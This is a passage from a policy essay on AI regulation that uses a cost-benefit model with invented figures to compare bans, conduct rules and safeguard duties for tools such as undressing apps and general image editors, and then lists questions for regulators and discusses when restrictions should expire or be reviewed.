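Shavell measures the result of a rule as the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm and the cost of enforcement. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic model of AI regulation, uses a similar measure. Anderljung and Hazell's proposed ratios compare the harm a restriction prevents with the lawful value it destroys. A regulator choosing between a ban and a conduct rule must also consider evasion and the cost of enforcement.

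Let h be the harm a tool causes each year and b the yearly value of its lawful uses, in the same units. The net benefit of each remedy, compared with doing nothing, is:

- Ban = (1 − e)h − sb − k
- Conduct rule = dh − cb − m

Under the ban, e is the share of the harm that continues through evasion, s the share of lawful value that users lose, and k the cost of enforcement. Under the conduct rule, d is the share of the harm that the threat of punishment prevents. The share of lawful value lost because people become afraid to use the tool is c, and m is the cost of enforcement. The ban is better when:

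(1 − e − d)h > (s − c)b + (k − m)

The left side is the extra harm the ban prevents. The right side is the extra lawful value it destroys plus any extra cost of enforcing it.

The following figures are invented. Two tools each cause harm of 100 a year. For either tool, a ban would prevent 60 per cent of the harm, and a conduct rule would prevent 20 per cent without discouraging any lawful use. Either remedy would cost 10 to enforce. One tool is made for undressing people in images and has lawful uses worth 5, all of which a ban would destroy. The other is a general image editor with lawful uses worth 2,000. A ban would destroy only 30 per cent of that value, because people could do the rest of the work by other means.

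A third possible remedy is a safeguard duty, like the one the European Union applies to general image editors. Suppose it prevents half the harm, removes 1 per cent of the lawful value and costs 15.

| Remedy | Undressing tool | General image editor |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 60 − 5 − 10 = 45 | 60 − 600 − 10 = −550 |
| Conduct rule | 20 − 0 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 0 − 10 = 10 |
| Safeguard duty | 50 − 0.05 − 15 ≈ 35 | 50 − 20 − 15 = 15 |

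The ban is the best remedy for the undressing tool but a very bad one for the editor, although both tools cause the same harm. For the editor, the ban would do as well as the conduct rule only if it destroyed no more than 2 per cent of the lawful value, which would require it to work much like a good filter.

The safeguard duty has a small advantage over the conduct rule. This advantage would disappear if users lost 1.25 per cent of the lawful value to the safeguards instead of 1 per cent. But the figures for the conduct rule are generous, because they assume that the threat of prosecution discourages nobody from lawful use. If satirists and journalists gave up just 1 per cent of the editor's lawful value for fear of prosecution, the conduct rule would yield −10.

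Even with evasion, a ban on the undressing tool is better than the conduct rule as long as less than 75 per cent of the harm continues. That share is hard to predict because harm does not fall in proportion to supply, as the campaign against magnet sets showed. For a downloadable model, the share may also grow after the ban begins, as people retrain their copies and pass them on.

If an order applies to only one company and rivals offer the same tool, both abusers and lawful users can switch to the rivals. The order therefore prevents little harm and destroys little value. A regulator might mistake the small loss of value for proof that the order is well targeted, when it only means that the order changes very little.

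### Combining remedies and setting their strictness

On these figures, adding the conduct rule to the safeguard duty would bring no net benefit. The safeguards leave harm of 50, and punishment prevents a fifth of that, or 10, which equals the cost of enforcing the rule. The result changes if the safeguards also help to identify offenders. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a company could make its model's output traceable, so that police with a warrant can find out who produced it. If tracing let the conduct rule prevent 40 per cent of the remaining harm, the two remedies together would yield 25, more than either alone.

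The strictness of a safeguard duty also matters. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies a language model and other companies that adapt it. In this model, moderate safety requirements for the supplier are beneficial when the other companies also invest in safety, but very strict ones can drive the supplier out of the market. The duty then has the same effect as a ban, including the loss of lawful value.

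A clear standard can also increase lawful activity. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) note that because courts make mistakes, even a careful company may fear ruinous damages and stay out of a useful business. The state can inspect companies in advance and reduce or remove the liability of those that meet its standard. A company whose image editor's filters passed an independent test, for example, could face lower damages. A full exemption would be riskier, because the company would have less reason to fix weaknesses that the test had missed.

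### What the calculation leaves out

An expected harm of 100 a year may consist of many small losses or of a 1 per cent chance each year of losing 10,000, and the calculation gives the same result for both. But a regulator can learn from small losses and adjust the remedy, whereas adjusting it after an irreversible disaster would be too late. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) explain that people can learn about a new technology by using it more widely, which may spread a danger that nobody can undo, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. In their model, the best protection against the worst case is a limit on the technology's growth rate that the regulator adjusts as people learn more. This supports a temporary restriction over a permanent ban, though regulators would first need a measure of growth that companies cannot easily manipulate.

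Some rights should not depend on whether a tool's total benefits exceed its total harms. If the editor's lawful uses were worth ten times as much, that comparison would weaken the case for protecting the people in the pictures, even though the harm to them would be the same. Nobody should have to accept a fake sexual picture of herself because other people enjoy editing their holiday photographs. Rights can also protect a tool's users. A government is not entitled to ban a political cartoonist's software simply because it expects the ban to do more good than harm.

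The calculation also leaves out who bears the loss. A million users who each lose €1 count the same as a hundred victims who each lose €10,000. Shavell omits distribution from his analysis because governments can correct it through taxes and welfare payments. This simplification is reasonable for differences in income. But no tax system transfers money from the users of image editors to the women whom other users have humiliated, and money would not undo the humiliation.

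The estimates may also be badly wrong. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on the extreme risks of AI, in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. Suppose the harm from a general-purpose model could be either 20 or 2,000 a year, and the other figures are the same as for the image editor.

| Remedy | If the harm is 20 | If the harm is 2,000 |
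|---|---|---|
| Ban | −598 | 590 |
| Conduct rule | −6 | 390 |
| Safeguard duty | −25 | 965 |

The ban is by far the worst choice at the low estimate but better than the conduct rule at the high one, so two honest regulators could reach opposite conclusions about it. The safeguard duty is a good choice under uncertainty if the safeguards do stop half the harm, because it loses little when the harm is small and prevents a great deal when it is large. For severe dangers, regulators should trust that figure of one half less than any other, because the most determined attackers are the most likely to get past a filter.

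### Questions for a regulator

A regulator can use the calculation to decide what to investigate, even without every number. In the first example, replacing the undressing tool with the general editor changes the ban's result by 595. Going from no evasion to complete evasion changes it by 100, because a ban can prevent at most all of the harm. A regulator should therefore usually examine lawful uses before evasion. It should consider catastrophic harm and rights before either, because they determine whether the calculation is an acceptable guide.

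1. Could the harm be catastrophic or irreversible? If there is specific evidence that it could, the regulator should restrict the ability temporarily while it learns more. A general warning that AI might be dangerous is not enough.
2. What do rights and the law already settle? Tools for making child abuse images need no weighing of benefits. A legislature may also have given the regulator no power to ban a single use, as the US Food and Drug Administration discovered with shock devices, and an order against one company has to relate to what that company did.
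3. How much lawful value would people lose that they could not get elsewhere? If there is hardly any, the regulator should ban the product.
4. Can the authorities find the people who misuse the tool, and would a penalty deter them? If so, the regulator should punish the misuse and leave the tool alone.
5. Can the company stop a much larger share of misuse than of lawful use, and can an inspector check this? If so, a safeguard duty is appropriate. If only the user's identity separates the two, the company should limit access.
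6. How will people evade the chosen remedy? The regulator may need to include search engines and payment companies, or to act before a developer publishes a model. If evasion would still defeat the remedy, it should choose another.
7. Who will bear the remaining harm and the lost benefits? The regulator may be able to exempt researchers, for example, or make compensation easier for victims to obtain.
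8. When will the remedy end, and what evidence would change it sooner?

The regulator should compare its preferred remedy with the realistic milder ones, but it should not have to prove that every milder remedy would fail. That burden defeated most of the first American asbestos ban.

The table applies the questions to five cases.

| Case | Deciding fact | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Undressing website | It has hardly any lawful use | Ban, with pressure on the companies that help it find customers |
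| General image editor | It has many lawful uses, and filters can stop much of the abuse | Safeguard duty |
| Shop that buys fake reviews | Investigators can identify the business that benefits | Penalties for the shop |
| Pharmacy chain that ignored its own rules on facial recognition | Conditions would depend on staff who have not followed them | Temporary ban on that use by that chain |
| Model with unusual hacking skills | Defenders need the same skills as attackers | Access for verified users, with an early review |

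Choosing a remedy for a writing assistant like Rytr's is harder, because nobody knows how many of its subscribers wrote honest reviews. A cap on reviews per subscriber would work for almost any number of honest reviewers, so it is better than a remedy that depends on guessing that number.

### Expiry and review

An expiry date ends a remedy unless the authority renews it. A review date requires the authority to reconsider the remedy, which stays in force in the meantime. The choice matters because agencies and legislatures are often slow, and it determines whether a restriction lapses or stays in force when they miss the date.

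Most restrictions on tools with lawful uses should expire, because the lawful value can grow quickly. Suppose the lawful uses of the undressing tool in the example grow by half each year, perhaps because doctors and clothes designers start using the same software. The ban is better than the conduct rule while those uses are worth less than 40. They would be worth 38 after five years and 57 after six. A five-year order would therefore end at about the right time, while a twenty-year order, which the Federal Trade Commission usually issues, would continue for fourteen years after the ban became the worse choice.

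Review dates suit rules against harms that nobody expects to become acceptable. A ban on tools for making child abuse images, for example, should not lapse because a parliament did not renew it in time. The EU AI Act's *Article 112*, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess once a year, for a limited period, whether to amend the list of prohibited AI practices. That list now includes undressing tools. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* gives a reason to expect amendments, noting that the EU had to add a chapter on general-purpose models while it was still drafting the Act.

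Scheduled reviews are too slow for some changes, so a regulator should also reopen a restriction if a serious incident occurs, if someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, or if a new safeguard makes a milder remedy possible. Before the remedy starts, the regulator should decide what to count, such as complaints, visits to banned sites or successful tests by inspectors. It should then keep counting it the same way, which the American agency did not do with magnet injuries.

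Frequent revision puts investments at risk. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell explains that companies can rarely insure against a change in the law, because it causes losses to many of them at once. A hospital that builds its scheduling around a permitted AI system may lose its investment if the rule changes two years later. Regulators can reduce this risk by publishing in advance what evidence would lead to a change and giving existing users time to adapt. An emergency may leave no time for these steps, but most revisions are not responses to emergencies.

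### Objections to the questions

An agency may have none of the figures it needs to answer these questions. The company often has them, but it has a reason to exaggerate the lawful uses and play down the abuse. *Robust Technology Regulation* makes a similar point about scientists and private laboratories, who often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. A regulator can demand usage records and penalise false ones. It can also judge whether the lawful value lost is above or below the break-even point, which is easier than estimating the exact loss. For the general editor the break-even point was 2 per cent, and few people would believe that a complete ban could lose less than that.

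Companies may also satisfy a safeguard duty only on paper. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* distinguishes documents the provider controls from evaluations the regulator controls, and treats them as having different effects. A company can describe an excellent filter that fails whenever a user rewords a request. The fifth question is therefore whether an inspector can check the safeguard. An authority without the staff to run its own tests should expect less from a safeguard duty than the example assumes.

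Some scholars doubt that anyone can foresee AI harms well enough to choose a remedy in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI systems behave in unexpected ways once people use them, so the law needs better remedies for harm that has already happened. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also prefers judge-made law, which adapts to actual harms, over statutes that address hypothetical ones. These are good reasons to keep liability alongside any regulation, as Shavell's model recommends. They are much weaker when no court could repair the harm or when victims cannot find the person responsible.

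Answering the eight questions also takes time, and the harm continues meanwhile. In January 2026, Grok's users were making sexualised images so quickly that a month's study would have been far too slow. A regulator or court can first issue a short provisional order against the specific abuse, as the Dutch judge did, and work through the questions while it is in force. The order should expire on a fixed date, because an agency that has already stopped the harm has little reason to hurry for the sake of lawful users.
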